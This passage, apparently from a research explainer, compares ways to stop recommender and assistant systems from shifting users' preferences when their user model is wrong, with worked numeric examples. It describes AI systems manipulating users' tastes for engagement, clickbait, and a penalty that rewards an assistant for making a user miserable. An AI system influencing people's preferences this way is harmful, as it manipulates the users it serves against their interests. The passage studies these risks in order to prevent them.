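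The choice of baseline also favours inaction. Never pushing has a shift of zero by definition, so the company is never penalised for its uncertainty about what a random feed does to people. This seems acceptable for a news app, but much less so for a therapy chatbot or a teaching assistant, where beneficial influence may be the main reason for building the system. A robust penalty would be based on the largest change such a chatbot might cause, which could be a client's recovery. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that developers might reconsider building a system if it has no room for unambiguously good actions.

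A penalty of this kind also doesn't always prevent harmful influence. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He doesn't pursue it if left alone, but an AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would then be averse to the life he had chosen. Making him a poet is a success by the preferences he would otherwise have had, but it scores −10 at every step by the preferences he ends up with, so $D$ is negative and subtracting it gives the assistant a bonus for making him miserable. Setting negative values of $D$ to zero would remove the bonus, but the developers would still have to decide how much weight to give his original ambition.

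### Other ways to allow for a wrong model

A more common approach in reinforcement learning is to penalize uncertainty. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes three influential methods from 2020 and 2021. MOReL discourages policies from entering regions where the model is uncertain, MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, and COMBO builds in conservatism in a similar way. These methods need no Λ, because they usually measure uncertainty from the model, for example by how much the predictions of several trained copies differ. This makes them unsuitable for hidden causes, because the copies all learn the same wrong rate from the logs and the penalty is then close to zero. The penalty also applies to uncertainty of any kind, so if the logs contain few gardening stories, the recommender will avoid them, even though nobody suspects that they change users' preferences.

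A company can also keep the new policy close to one it trusts. In the example, it could allow at most two pushes in ten steps, which leads to the middle schedule without an estimate of the switching rate. But the trusted policy may not deserve that trust, especially if it is a previous ranking that has already shifted people's preferences. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that both approaches give up some of the ability to generalise, which is the reason for using a learned model.

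Averaging over models gives a less cautious answer than planning for the worst one. Suppose the company thinks a push is equally likely to have a 10% or a 35% chance of switching a user. The average scores are 7.46 for always pushing, 7.33 for pushing twice and 7.00 for never pushing, so the company would always push, whereas under the worst-case rule it would never push. Averaging is the better rule if there is good evidence for the probabilities. If there are hidden causes, the probabilities can't be estimated from the logs, so the answer depends on a guess. In this example, the company would never push if it gave the lower rate a weight of 10% instead of 50%.

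A hard limit replaces the weight λ with a maximum shift that cannot be exceeded, however much engagement would result. With a limit of 25 percentage points, constant pushing fails even at Λ = 1, where it shifts preferences by 47 points. Pushing twice shifts them by 13 points and stays within the limit until Λ reaches about 1.84. A regulator can write down and check a limit more easily than a weight, but a limit leaves a shift of 24 points unpenalized and forbids one of 26. A limit of zero is the constraint that led to inaction in the work of Carroll, Foote and colleagues.

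Some researchers have proposed making the recommender short-sighted, so that it can't plan to change people's tastes for a later reward. This helped in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, where the next-click recommender had a higher sum than the long-term one when neither was penalized. It works less well when influencing users brings an immediate reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks today but reduces trust later. Only a system with a long horizon learns to avoid it, which they note was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

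All of these methods take the model's errors as given. The alternative is to repair the model where it matters. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains a critic, a second network that learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and uses it to direct data collection to the regions that the simulator models badly. The approach also extends to errors in the reward, which in a recommender would include a wrong choice model.

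Bhamidipaty and colleagues repair a model without new data from the environment by training it on judgments of which of two simulated sequences is more realistic. They request these judgments for the situations where the model is most uncertain. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 judgments raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the requests were spread evenly. The judgments came from a program that knew the true maze. The method is intended for human judges, who can easily see that walking through a wall is unrealistic. They probably couldn't judge as easily whether a simulated reader's taste for sensational news is growing at a realistic speed.

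For preferences, a small randomized experiment on the push itself is likely to be the better fix. Suppose 400 randomly chosen users get a single push and 10% of them switch. The 95% interval for the switching rate is then about 7% to 13%, which corresponds to a Λ of 1.3. If each later push has the same effect as the first, pushing twice is the best schedule and scores at least 7.81. Without the experiment, a company that couldn't rule out a Λ of 3.5 would have settled for a score of 7.00.
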